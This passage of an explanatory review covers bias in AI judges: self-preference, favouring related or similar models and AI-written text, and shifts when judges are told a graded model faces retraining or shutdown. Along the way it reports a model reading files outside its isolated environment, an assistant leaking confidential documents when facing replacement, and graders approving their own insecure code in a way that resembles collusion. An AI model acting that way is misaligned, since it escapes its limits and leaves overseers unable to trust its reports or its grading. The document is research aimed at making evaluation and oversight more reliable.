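Mythos 5.1 is also no longer the newest Claude model. Anthropic published the card for Opus 5.5 three weeks later, and the next Fable and Mythos models followed in November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Because this bias can disappear and return from one model to the next, each grader has to be tested separately.

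#### What the test can't rule out

Anthropic has used this test to defend other results. For the Mythos Preview card, a version of Opus 4.6 graded about 1,000 transcripts per model on how well the model followed Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. Mythos Preview beat all earlier Claude models on eight of 15 dimensions and roughly tied with the next best on the rest. Anthropic acknowledged that the scores might reflect the grader's biases but did not consider this a large factor, and pointed to the self-preference test in the Opus 4.6 card.

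That test shows only that the name "Claude" hardly changes Opus 4.6's scores. Anthropic also notes that a grader may score a model favorably because the two reason about situations in the same way. Swapping the name on a transcript would not reveal this, because the reasoning stays the same under either name and affects both scores equally.

### Claude's review of Anthropic's own assessment

In practice, a grader's context often shows whose work it is reading. When Claude Mythos 5 reviewed the draft alignment chapter for Mythos 5.1, the prompt opened with "Hi Claude!" and named the models that the chapter assessed. Anthropic gave the reviewer access to many internal chat channels, which held most of the staff's discussion of the assessment, and let it use other agents to investigate particular points. The prompt asked it not to read discussions of earlier reviews of this kind, so that they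 would not influence its opinion.

The review, which was favorable overall, noted that the draft reported bad news plainly, including that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, and that the figures it spot-checked matched the underlying data. Its criticism concerned what the draft left out:

- During outside testing, the model had read files beyond the isolated environment it was supposed to stay in. Anthropic's staff had grouped this incident with two other observations, which the draft covered only in aggregate. Anthropic replied that it needed permission from outside partners to describe them, and that neither was as concerning.
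- The draft did not mention a borderline audit result about sensitive content. Anthropic replied that the result was within the range of chance.
- The list of the audit's blind spots omitted some that staff had identified, such as thin coverage of rare but serious behavior. Anthropic replied that no feasible number of tests could characterize such rare behavior well.

The reviewer could have made these specific points only by comparing the draft with the internal record, so the review was substantive. But it also concluded that none of the omissions amounted to a material misrepresentation, and slight leniency could affect an overall judgment like that. Anthropic could roughly estimate such leniency by deliberately removing important findings from a draft and counting how many of the removals the reviewer noticed. Swapping the author's name would not work, because thousands of internal messages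 would reveal the true author.

### "Your own selection"

Another problem with Anthropic's test is that a grader might score a transcript higher because it associates the name "Claude" with careful work, not because the name is its own. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which models from three companies scored blog posts labeled with different model names. The label "Claude" raised scores and "Gemini" lowered them, whichever model was judging. Claude therefore appeared to favor itself and Gemini to underrate itself, but both may have been reacting to the names' reputations.

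Chae and colleagues used the labels "your own selection" and "another language model", without brand names. They also wanted the graded work to have no writing style, so their ten models selected text instead of writing it. Each model received 200 one-sentence ingredients for a story, covering events, characters, settings and style, and picked the 20 it found most useful for a single story. Each did this 30 times, which produced 300 sets in total. The models' selections differed enough that a simple program comparing the sets could identify which model had picked a given set about half the time, compared with 10% by chance.

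The same ten models then graded every set, at first without labels, from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence, how much the ingredients added to each other's meaning, and whether the story would be worth telling. Seven of the ten gave their own sets higher average scores than other models' sets. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but almost every judge gave Kimi's sets high scores. The team excluded Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3 because they gave nearly every set one of two adjacent scores. After the team adjusted for the quality of each model's sets and the strictness of each judge, the average self-preference among the other eight judges was 0.003 points. A different analysis with all ten judges also found no significant self-preference.

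For the test of labels, the team matched each judge's own sets with sets by other models that the judge had scored almost the same. This gave 40 pairs per judge. A judge had only 30 sets of its own, so some of them went into more than one pair. Each set then appeared under both labels, so half the labels were false. The team fitted the scores to this equation:

score = *β*₀ + *β*_L × label + *β*_A × author + *β*_LA × label × author + judge + set.

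Here "label" is 1 if the prompt says that the judge made the selection and 0 otherwise, and "author" is 1 if the judge really made it. The last two terms account for differences between judges and between sets. The estimates were +0.43 for the label, +0.02 for the true author and −0.01 for the combination. The small effect of the true author was expected because the team had matched the sets to have equal scores, but the near-zero value for the combination means that a false label raised scores about as much as a true one. Sets averaged about 4.9 when labeled as the judge's own and about 4.5 when labeled as another model's, regardless of who had made them.

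#### Bonus or penalty?

A gap of 0.43 points could mean that judges overrate work under their own label, underrate work under the other label, or both. The team compared each judge's labeled scores with the scores it had given without labels. These are seven of the ten judges:

| Judge | Change when labeled as its own | Change when labeled as another model's | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | +0.13 | −0.52 | 0.65 |
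| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.18 | −0.44 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44 | +0.10 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 | 0.19 |

All ten judges scored work higher when it was labeled as their own than when it was labeled as another model's. Six raised scores for work labeled as their own and lowered them for work labeled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores, and GPT-5.5 only lowered them. The result for Opus 4.7 agrees with Anthropic's finding that this model was biased, and it suggests that the reputation of the name "Claude" was not the only cause.

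A simple average over the ten judges gives a bonus of 0.15 points and a penalty of 0.28, so about two thirds of the gap comes from marking down other models. This split is less certain than the gap itself because both labels tell the judge that a language model made the selection, while the unlabeled prompt does not. If judges mark stories down for being machine-made, the bonus would look too small and the penalty too large. Llama 4 Maverick's scores fell with either label, which would fit this explanation.

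#### A label can also lower a score

Choosing story ingredients is an unusual task, so Chae and colleagues repeated the test with research proposals. The ten models wrote 90 proposals, and a model that was not among the judges rewrote them all in a uniform style. On scales from 1 to 10, labeling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by 0.20 points, novelty by 0.24 and excitement by 0.21. The label lowered feasibility by 0.12 and had no significant effect on expected effectiveness.

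So the label doesn't make a judge more generous on every criterion. The judge may treat a proposal labeled as its own as bolder, and bold proposals tend to be harder to carry out, but the experiment didn't test this explanation. Designers who combine several criteria into one score could miss the label's effects, because a positive effect on novelty and a negative one on feasibility could cancel out in the total while still changing which proposals win on each criterion.

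Neither task has an answer key, but at least one of the two scores must be wrong, because the same work can't deserve both.

### When the conversation implies the author

Many AI agents check their own work without a label saying it is theirs. For example, a user asks a coding agent to fix a bug, then asks whether the new code is safe to merge. Nobody says who wrote the code, but it is obvious from the conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether this arrangement makes models judge their own work more leniently.

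Chat models receive a conversation as a series of turns, each marked as coming from the user or the assistant. The team compared three ways of presenting a patch, which is a proposed change to a program:

- In the baseline, a new conversation begins and the patch appears in the user's turn.
- In the previous-turn format, the patch appears in an earlier assistant turn, and the user then asks the model to rate it.
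- In the same-turn format, the model writes the patch and rates it within a single reply.

Khullar and colleagues define self-attribution bias as occurring when a model gives a more favorable rating in either assistant format than in the baseline. They tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.

#### Approving insecure code

In one experiment, the team took real programming problems and planted comments in the code that appeared to come from the project's maintainer. The comments encouraged unsafe practices, such as running system commands insecurely. The team kept only the patches in which the model had followed this advice, so every patch contained a security weakness. The models then rated how risky each patch was and said whether it should be approved.

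Models rated patches as less risky when the conversation presented the patches as the models' own work. In one setting, a grader became five times as likely to approve a patch that had followed the planted advice. Since no patch in this experiment deserved approval, the extra approvals were all mistakes.

Some shifts in other tasks were extreme. In a simulated office, an AI assistant that faced replacement could forward confidential documents to outsiders. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a real leak 9 or 10 out of 10 in the baseline but 0 when the leak was presented as its own action. Complete reversals in the other direction were one-fifth to one-tenth as common. An average over many transcripts could hide such cases, so a small average bias is only partly reassuring.

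#### Telling good patches from bad ones

The team also measured how well models could tell working patches from broken ones. Each patch had to pass a set of automatic tests, which gave the researchers an answer key. They summarized the models' accuracy with a number called AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It has a simple meaning. Pick one working patch and one broken patch at random. Then

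AUROC = P(working patch gets the higher rating) + ½ × P(both get the same rating).

A perfect grader has an AUROC of 1, and a grader that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5. In the baseline, the grader's AUROC was 0.99, which means it put about one pair in 100 in the wrong order. Its AUROC fell to 0.92 in the previous-turn format, or about eight wrong pairs in 100, and to 0.89 in the same-turn format, or about 11 in 100.

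AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings, so general leniency would not have lowered it. If a grader gives two working patches an 8 and a 9, and two broken ones a 4 and a 6, the working patch is rated higher in all four working-broken pairs, and the AUROC is 1. Adding one point to every rating leaves it at 1. Adding three points only to the broken patches raises them to 7 and 9. The working patch is then ahead in two pairs, tied in one and behind in one, so the AUROC falls to 0.625. The fall that Khullar and colleagues measured therefore means that the bias raised the ratings of bad patches more than those of good ones, and the individual ratings in their study show the same pattern.

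The baseline score of 0.99 is surprisingly high for a grader that only reads the code. The patches in this experiment were probably easier to tell apart than those in ordinary work, so the size of the drop may differ in other projects.

#### The grader's own work and other models' work

Part of the bias could come from the format, if models give higher ratings to anything in an assistant turn, whoever wrote it. To check this, the team placed other models' patches in the assistant turn, as if the grader had written them. The bias was then much smaller or absent in the coding tasks. When the researchers paired each grader with each author, the large effects occurred mostly when the grader and the author were the same model.

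The AUROC figures show the same pattern, with 0.99 in both assistant formats when the code came from another model. But *Self-Attribution Bias* is inconsistent about which model did the grading. The main text names Claude Sonnet 4, while the chart's caption says that GPT-5 graded its own code and Claude Sonnet 4 graded GPT-5's. If the caption is right, the comparison changed both the grader and whether the code was its own. The drop from 0.99 to 0.89 on a grader's own code doesn't depend on which version is right.

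The pattern had exceptions. In 200 computer-use scenarios, many involving phishing emails, the models underestimated the risk of actions that the conversation falsely attributed to them. The same happened with some essays. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason more before rating risky code did not consistently reduce the bias.

Developers can miss a grader's bias toward its own work because they often test it on a fixed set of examples written by people or other models. Suppose broken patches in the set score about 4 out of 10, and the developer decides to approve anything rated 7 or higher. If the finished product then asks the model to rate code it has just written, broken patches may start to reach 7. The original test would not reveal this, because the bias mostly appears on the model's own work.

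### Why a stated author matters less than an implied one

Khullar and colleagues also tested explicit labels. They kept insecure patches in the user's turn and told the grader that it had written the patch, that another model had written it, or nothing about who wrote it. Each model's average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale across these conditions. The ratings shifted far more when the same model judged the patch as part of its own conversation.

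A statement such as "you wrote this patch" is a claim in the prompt, and the model can examine the patch without relying on that claim. But a patch in the assistant's own turn is part of the behavior that the model is continuing. To rate it as dangerous, the model has to produce a conversation in which the assistant does something reckless and then condemns it. The team suggests that the earlier output acts as a kind of commitment, and that training models to behave as coherent agents may distort their evaluations.

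This can't be the whole explanation, since other models' code in the same position usually had little effect. Having written the code isn't enough either, because the model judged its own code accurately when it appeared in a user's turn. The bias is strongest only when the model wrote the code and the code appears in the model's own earlier turn. That turn may affect the rating only if the model has some sign that it really is its own, such as code of the kind it would write. The team did not identify the mechanism.

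The weak effect of explicit labels is closer to the results on stories than it first appears. The 0.43 points that Chae and colleagues found amount to about 7% of the distance between the lowest and highest scores. Half a point out of ten is 5%. The effect on the overall scores of research proposals was about 2%, and Mythos 5.1's bias in Anthropic's test was 1%. Labels may matter most when a judge has little other evidence to base a score on. A judge can check whether an agent gave itself extra permissions, but not whether a set of story ingredients is a 4 or a 5. This explanation is a guess, because the experiments also used different models and wording.

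Khullar and colleagues also conclude that a grader approving its own insecure code behaves much as it would if it were colluding to cover for itself, but that the models in these experiments are very unlikely to have been scheming. Developers therefore can't treat such approvals as decisive evidence of scheming, and the approvals would still be unsafe without it.

### Coding agents and their own company's code

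*The Quiet Bundling*, an article on the Free Systems blog, tests whether coding agents are fair to code that carries their own company's name. Two agents, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.3, each reviewed 25 short pieces of Python code across five levels of quality. The prompt attributed the code at random to Claude, Codex or a human programmer, or named no author.

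Neither agent meaningfully favored its own company. Claude rated code labeled as Claude's and code labeled as Codex's about equally, while Codex slightly preferred code labeled as its own. Both gave their highest ratings to code labeled as human, which is hard to explain as loyalty to their developers.

The project collected about 3,600 decisions across three experiments, but fewer than half came from the code review (the other two account for 1,950). With only 25 pieces of code, the review could easily have missed a bias as small as the one in Mythos 5.1. It also attached names to code that the agents had not just written, so it did not test the situation where Khullar and colleagues saw the strongest effect. The two sets of results are compatible, because an agent can be fair to code labeled with its company's name and still be too easy on a patch it has just written.

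The agents did favor their own companies when asked to choose a model rather than grade work. In one experiment, they added an AI feature to a program and could use any company's software toolkit. Claude chose Anthropic's more than 80% of the time, and Codex almost always chose OpenAI's. In the other, they designed evaluation systems for tasks such as certifying elections and reviewing clinical trials. When the prompt listed no candidates, both agents almost always chose their own company's model as the judge.

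Much of Claude's preference came from the software around the model. Claude Code gives the model standing instructions and a list of skills, one of which concerns building with Anthropic's toolkit. When the prompt recommended a competitor as judge, Opus 4.6 still appointed Claude 92% of the time inside Claude Code, compared with 7% without it. Anthropic had also found that Haiku 4.5 showed more favoritism when the prompt reminded it that it was Claude. But the code reviews also ran in Claude Code and showed no such favoritism, so a reminder of identity affects some decisions much more than others.

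The choice of judge matters even if the judge ignores names. A developer who accepts the agent's design may end up with a model grading its own output. If the system also prompts for the grade as a follow-up in the same conversation, it recreates the conditions under which models approved insecure code. Moving the work to a new conversation is a simple precaution, but it doesn't help if the judge recognizes the writing.

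## Judges that favor related or similar models

A developer who suspects that a model overrates its own work can have another model grade that work instead, but few judges are fully independent of the models they grade. Models are trained on overlapping text, and many are versions of one another or were trained on one another's output. A judge might therefore favor related models, unrelated models that make the same mistakes, or AI-written text in general.

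### Preference leakage

Answers written by a large model are a cheap source of training data for a smaller one, known as the student. Developers may then use the same large model to judge the student. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes the bias that can result. The student picks up the large model's habits from the training data, and the judge then scores it higher for having them.

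Their experiments cover three relations between the judge and the generator, which is the model that wrote the training data:

- Same model: the judge wrote the training data itself.
- Inheritance: one of the two descends from the other, through further training or through training on its output.
- Same family: the two are different versions or sizes of one line of models, such as GPT.

The team gave 30,000 prompts to each of three generators: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. They trained separate copies of a small model, Mistral-7B, on each generator's answers, and did the same with Qwen2.5-14B. They started from versions that had not yet learned to follow instructions, since that training might already have included another model's answers. The students then answered the questions in two public benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, and the generators judged pairs of students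 against each other. These are the AlpacaEval results for two of the Mistral students:

| Judge | GPT-4o's student wins | Gemini's student wins |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 36.8% | 63.2% |

Both judges saw the same answers, so the quality of the answers can't explain why they disagree. To measure the disagreement, the team uses the formula

leakage score = ½ × [(*W*₁ − *A*₁) ÷ *A*₁ + (*W*₂ − *A*₂) ÷ *A*₂],

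where *W* is the win rate a student gets from its own generator and *A* is its average win rate under both judges. GPT-4o's student averages 45.95%, and the 55.1% from GPT-4o is 19.9% above that. Gemini's student averages 54.05%, and the 63.2% from Gemini is 16.9% above that. The leakage score is the mean of the two, 18.4%. When the students are about equally good, the score is close to the gap between the two judges in percentage points, which here is 18.3.

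For the other relations, the team kept the same pair of generators and changed the judges or added a generation of students:

| Relation between judge and generator | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, different prompts | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
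| Same family, older series | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |

In the inheritance tests, the first students wrote the training data for a second set of students. The original large models then judged this second set, and their bias was almost as strong as before. Small differences between the rows mean little, because rewording the judge's prompt moved the Arena-Hard score for the first row from 28.7% to 38.7%. The last row is also hard to interpret. Its judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, were weaker models, and a judge that guesses more will produce a lower leakage score whether or not it is related to the models it judges.

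GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 showed almost no leakage when paired with each other (−0.1% with Mistral students and 1.7% with Qwen students), but pairing either one with Gemini produced scores between 16% and 28%. The leakage score can't show which of two judges is biased, so the team had people compare the students' answers to 100 questions. Measured against those human comparisons, Gemini was the most biased toward its own students and Llama the least.

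The high scores come from students that learned to imitate the generator's answers. The score fell from 23.6% to 5.2% when students learned instead from the generator's choices between pairs of answers, and was −2.7% when they only saw four of the generator's answers as examples in the prompt. Imitation seems to be what passes on the habits that the judge later rewards.

#### Do judges recognize their students?

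The judges in this experiment apparently didn't know which answers came from their students. When Li and colleagues showed them two answers and asked which one their own student had written, the judges were right between 30% and 52% of the time, no better than chance. But a small program trained to tell the three generators' students apart was right 82% of the time, so the answers carried traces of their origin. A judge could respond to such traces without being able to identify their source.

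To find out which traces mattered, the team had another model rewrite the answers without changing their meaning. Removing the distinctive style cut the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing the formatting cut it to 9.8%. The same changes cut the score for Llama and Gemini less, from 18.8% to about 14.5%. Leakage was lowest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, where style should matter least.

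### Model families

Students are an extreme case, because developers train them to imitate a particular model. Evidence on ordinary members of a model family is more mixed. In *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to other models in their families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reports favoritism in every family it tested. Its method, which resembles the leakage score, tests whether a judge from the same family as a model supports that model's answers more than other judges do.

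Newer judges don't always show the effect. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) used GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 to grade explanations of how parts of a neural network work. Gemini scored the quality of GPT-5.4's descriptions at 0.58, while GPT-5.4 scored it at 0.48. On a second measure, each judge scored its own model slightly higher than the other judge did, but the ranking of the four models stayed the same. Favoritism can also be limited to particular qualities. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), which had models label personality traits in other models' answers, found significant but small family effects in 17 of 40 comparisons for Gemini and 13 of 40 for Claude.

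Models from the same family may share weaknesses as well as preferences. In *Chain-of-Models* (2026), a second judge reviewed Qwen2.5-72B's verdicts on questions that contained a misleading cue, such as a false appeal to authority. A second judge from the Qwen family raised accuracy on the authority questions from 66.5% to 74.0%. GPT-4o as second judge helped more than the Qwen model on three of the four kinds of cue, though this may be because it is harder to mislead rather than because it comes from a different family.

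### Models that make the same mistakes

Models from different families can make the same mistakes. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how similar models' mistakes are and tested whether judges favor models whose mistakes are most like their own.

#### Agreement beyond chance

Simply counting how often two models agree would be misleading, because accurate models agree whenever both are right. Suppose two models answer 100 questions with two options each, and each model gets 80 right. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the questions and both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. They therefore agree 68% of the time by chance. The similarity measure asks how much of the remaining room for agreement they use up:

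similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

If the two models actually agree on 84% of the questions, their similarity is (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. A value of 0 means they agree only as often as their accuracy predicts, and 1 means they always agree.

A similarity of 0.5 is worse for oversight than it may sound. Both models are wrong on 12 of the 100 questions, instead of the 4 expected by chance. If one grades the other without an answer key, it shares the mistaken belief behind 12 of the other's 20 errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) proposes a measure closer to this concern. Of the cases where at least one of two models is wrong, it is the share where both give the same wrong answer, corrected for chance. Before that correction, the share in the example is 12 out of 28, compared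 with 4 out of 36 if the errors were unrelated.

Goel and colleagues refine the simple version in two ways. With more than two options, they count two different wrong answers as disagreement. They also use the probability that each model gives to every option, so that a model split 51 to 49 doesn't count the same as one that is 99% sure. For each question they multiply the two models' probabilities for each option and add up the products. The average over all questions is the observed agreement. The chance agreement is

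*a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂) × average of 1/(*n* − 1),

where *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the average probabilities the models give to the correct option and *n* is the number of options in a question. The last factor is the chance that two unrelated wrong answers coincide. With two options it equals 1, which gives the 68% in the example.

#### Similarity and judges' scores

The team then tested nine judges on 39 models, using 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam collection. Each model answered every question once as multiple choice and once in its own words. The team used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge. The judges read only the free-text answers and marked each one right or wrong without an answer key.

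All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to them, and the correlation between similarity and marks averaged 0.84. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

Much of that correlation could come from accuracy, because weak models tend to be less similar to a strong judge and also deserve lower marks. The team therefore calculated partial correlations, which test whether the judge's scores and similarity still move together after removing the part of each that the models' accuracy predicts. The correlation stayed positive for every judge, ranging from 0.35 for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.65 for three of the smaller judges, so similarity accounts for between 12% and 42% of the variation in scores that accuracy leaves unexplained.

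Goel and colleagues compare this to human recruiters favoring candidates like themselves. The judges may instead be accepting false statements that they would make themselves, which similar models make most often. The team also notes that the results are correlational. Proving that similarity raises scores would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable, and nobody knows how to do that reliably.

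#### Better models share more of their errors

Goel and colleagues found that models' errors become more alike as the models improve, so this problem may not shrink over time. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and measured how similar each model was to models in the same group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both sets of questions they used. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reached the same conclusion with 349 models on one leaderboard and 71 on another. Among the 71, two closely related Llama models gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong.

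Some of these shared errors may not be errors. Benchmarks contain questions with faulty answer keys, and good models will agree on the correct answer, which the key marks as wrong. If three questions in 100 have a faulty key, they make up 6% of the apparent mistakes of a model that misses 50 questions, but 30% of those of a model that misses 10. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) describes one such question, where the key gave B and all four models tested answered D. The same study found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models were often confident in the wrong answers they shared, but it covered only 46 questions and the overlap was not statistically significant. Faulty keys could explain part of the trend, though no one has measured how much.

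#### Forecasting

Forecasts are checked against events, so they avoid the problem of faulty answer keys. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. A model's error on each question is its forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). The correlation between errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini, with a mean of 0.77. Excluding questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made almost no difference. Spiro estimates that consulting all three models is worth about as much as consulting 1.3 independent ones.

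The correlation of 0.77 probably exaggerates how much the models have in common, because all the errors are measured against the same outcomes, which alone makes them correlate. If two forecasters give every event a 30% chance, both have an error of 0.3 when an event doesn't happen and −0.7 when it does. Their errors correlate perfectly, even if 30% was the best possible forecast. The correlation therefore can't be compared with the similarity scores of Goel and colleagues, which correct for chance. All three models also overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared fault. Asking a second or third model would not have corrected this bias.

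### Judges of image captions

Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, looked for favoritism between every pair of 12 models that can read images. Each model wrote a one-sentence caption for each of 4,500 images. Every model then scored all 54,000 captions twice, once with human captions for reference and once without, for a total of 1,296,000 scores.

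To separate favoritism from quality, the team arranged the average scores in a table with a row for each caption writer and a column for each judge. They first rescaled every judge's column to the same average and spread, which removes differences in strictness. They then did the same for every writer's row, which removes differences in quality. A positive number in the resulting table means a judge favors a writer more than the other judges do.

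All 12 models had positive scores for their own captions. With reference captions, the scores ranged from 0.49 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 3.02 for InternVL2.5-8B. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro described a pile of wood as beehives and added a beekeeper who was not in the picture. Most judges scored this caption lower than they usually scored captions, but Gemini gave it full marks.

The method shows which judges favor which writers, but not by how much. If 11 judges give a writer 0.70 and the twelfth gives 0.71, the twelfth scores about 3.3, the highest possible, and it would score the same if it had given 0.95. InternVL's 3.02 therefore means that it stood out from the other judges, but the gap in actual points could be small.

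Some models also favored related models. Four of the models use a Qwen language model as their base, and 9 of the 12 scores they gave each other were positive. Almost none of the 495 possible groups of four models had more positive scores. LLaVA-1.5 favored two later LLaVA models, which reuse parts of its training data or data derived from it, much as in preference leakage. But GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, which come from different companies, also favored each other. Koyama and colleagues could not say whether shared training data or similar design caused this, because the developers of proprietary models don't publish those details. So knowing who made two models is not enough to tell whether one can judge the other fairly.

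### A preference for AI-written text

If models share enough habits, judges may favor AI-written text over human writing regardless of which model wrote it. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI–AI bias* with 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. For each item, they paired a human-written description with a model-written one and asked a model which product, paper or film it would recommend. They showed each pair in both orders. As a check on quality, human assistants made the same kind of choice without knowing who wrote each description.

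| Item | Writer of the AI text | People choosing the AI text | Models choosing the AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

The gap was by far the largest for products. That result is also the most convincing, because the human and model texts contained much the same facts: GPT-4 first reduced each human product description to a list of features, and the models wrote from that list. For films, the models wrote from only the title and year, so their summaries could differ from the human ones in content as well as style.

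Only 13 people took part, six for each kind of item, so the human percentages are rough. Some of the models' percentages may be too low, because a judge that often chooses by position has fewer chances to show a preference for a style. GPT-4, for example, picked whichever film came first 73% of the time. Laurito and colleagues warn that a preference for AI-written text could disadvantage people who don't use AI to write for them.

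#### Résumés

This can easily happen with job applications, since applicants use AI to write them and employers use it to read them. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang used 2,245 résumés that people had written before AI writing tools became common. Models wrote a new opening summary for each résumé from the rest of its contents. Each model then compared its own summary with the human one and chose the one it judged stronger.

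GPT-4o chose its own summary over the human one about 99 times in 100. That is a bias of 98%, the share of pairs in which it chose its own summary minus the share in which it chose the human one. When the researchers statistically controlled for features of the writing such as length, complexity and tone, the bias fell to 82% for GPT-4o, equivalent to choosing its own summary 91 times in 100, and to between 67% and 79% for the other large models. These controls can't capture everything that makes a summary good, but the judges tested also chose their own summaries when human raters thought the applicant's version was better. In a simulation of 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than those who wrote their own summaries.

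Most of what the study's title calls self-preferencing looks like a preference for AI writing. When the rival summary came from another model, the bias was much smaller and sometimes reversed. After the same controls, GPT-4o favored its own summaries over Llama 3.3's by only 5%, and it favored DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own by 18%. Only DeepSeek-V3 consistently favored its own summaries, by 12% to 16%. When human raters' judgments replaced the statistical controls, none of the biases between models was significant. An applicant would therefore gain much more from using any good model than from guessing which one the employer uses.

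### How much does shared taste explain?

Most of this favoritism can occur without the judge knowing whose work it is reading or wanting to help. *Who Judges Matters* provides the best estimate of how much shared taste contributes, based on how predictable each answer was to each judge. On average, judges assigned about twice as much probability to the words in related models' answers as to those in other models' answers. Adjusting for predictability reduced the estimated favoritism toward related models by 61%. Familiarity therefore seems to explain more than half of this favoritism, although Pombal and colleagues found that it only weakly explained how models judge their own code.

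The other 39% isn't necessarily loyalty. Predictability is only a rough measure of taste, so it may miss preferences that two related judges share, such as for bulleted lists or cautious conclusions. The judges may also share false beliefs. The 61% doesn't prove that predictability causes higher scores, since a text may be predictable to a model because it is written in the way the model has learned to regard as good.

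Identical text got a higher score when it was labeled as the judge's own, which shared taste can't explain. These label effects were mostly small, but GPT-4o's preference for AI-written résumés was very large and included résumés written by a competitor's model.

An unintentional bias can be harder to catch than a deliberate one. Suppose a model reports that it "verified" a result after only a cursory check, and a related judge has learned to use the word just as loosely. The judge will pass the transcript, and nothing in its reasoning will look suspicious, because by the judge's standard the model did nothing wrong.

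## Judges told what will happen to the model they grade

A low score can lead a developer to retrain a model or shut it down, and a high score can lead to its release. A judge may have this information because its prompt explains what the evaluation is for, or because it can read the files around its task. The consequences don't change the answer being graded, so a fair judge would ignore them. To test whether judges do, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, added a short notice about the consequences to the judge's prompt. They call such information stakes signaling.

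### The experiment

As in the tests with swapped author labels, the graded text stayed fixed. The team collected 1,520 answers to prompts from three benchmarks. HarmBench and WildGuard test whether models provide harmful help, and MT-Bench asks ordinary questions. A quarter of the answers were of each kind:

- correct answers, which were safe and helpful
- borderline answers, which were subtly harmful or misleading, such as an account of dangerous household chemicals with no safety advice
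- refusals
- overtly harmful answers, copied from existing datasets

The judges were three open models: Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-32B. The last, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek "distilled" by training it on the output of its much larger R1, writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Each judge labeled all 1,520 answers safe or unsafe under four sets of standing instructions, for a total of 18,240 judgments. The baseline instructions said only that the judge was a helpful AI assistant. The other three sets added, respectively, that models with consistently low scores would be retrained, that such models would be shut down permanently, and that models with consistently high scores would be deployed to millions of users.

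The main measure is the verdict shift:

verdict shift = % of answers flagged as unsafe with the notice − % flagged in the baseline.

If a judge flags 60 of 150 answers in the baseline and 51 with the notice, the shift is 34 − 40 = −6 percentage points. A negative number means that the judge let more answers pass. The shifts were largest for borderline answers:

| Judge | Benchmark | Flagged in baseline | Shift, retraining | Shift, shutdown | Shift, deployment |
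|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | HarmBench | 38.7% | −6.0 | −5.3 | −4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | WildGuard | 41.3% | 0.0 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | HarmBench | 33.1% | −7.1 | −2.3 | −9.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | WildGuard | 34.9% | −1.5 | −6.5 | +2.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | HarmBench | 38.7% | −6.0 | −5.3 | −7.3 |
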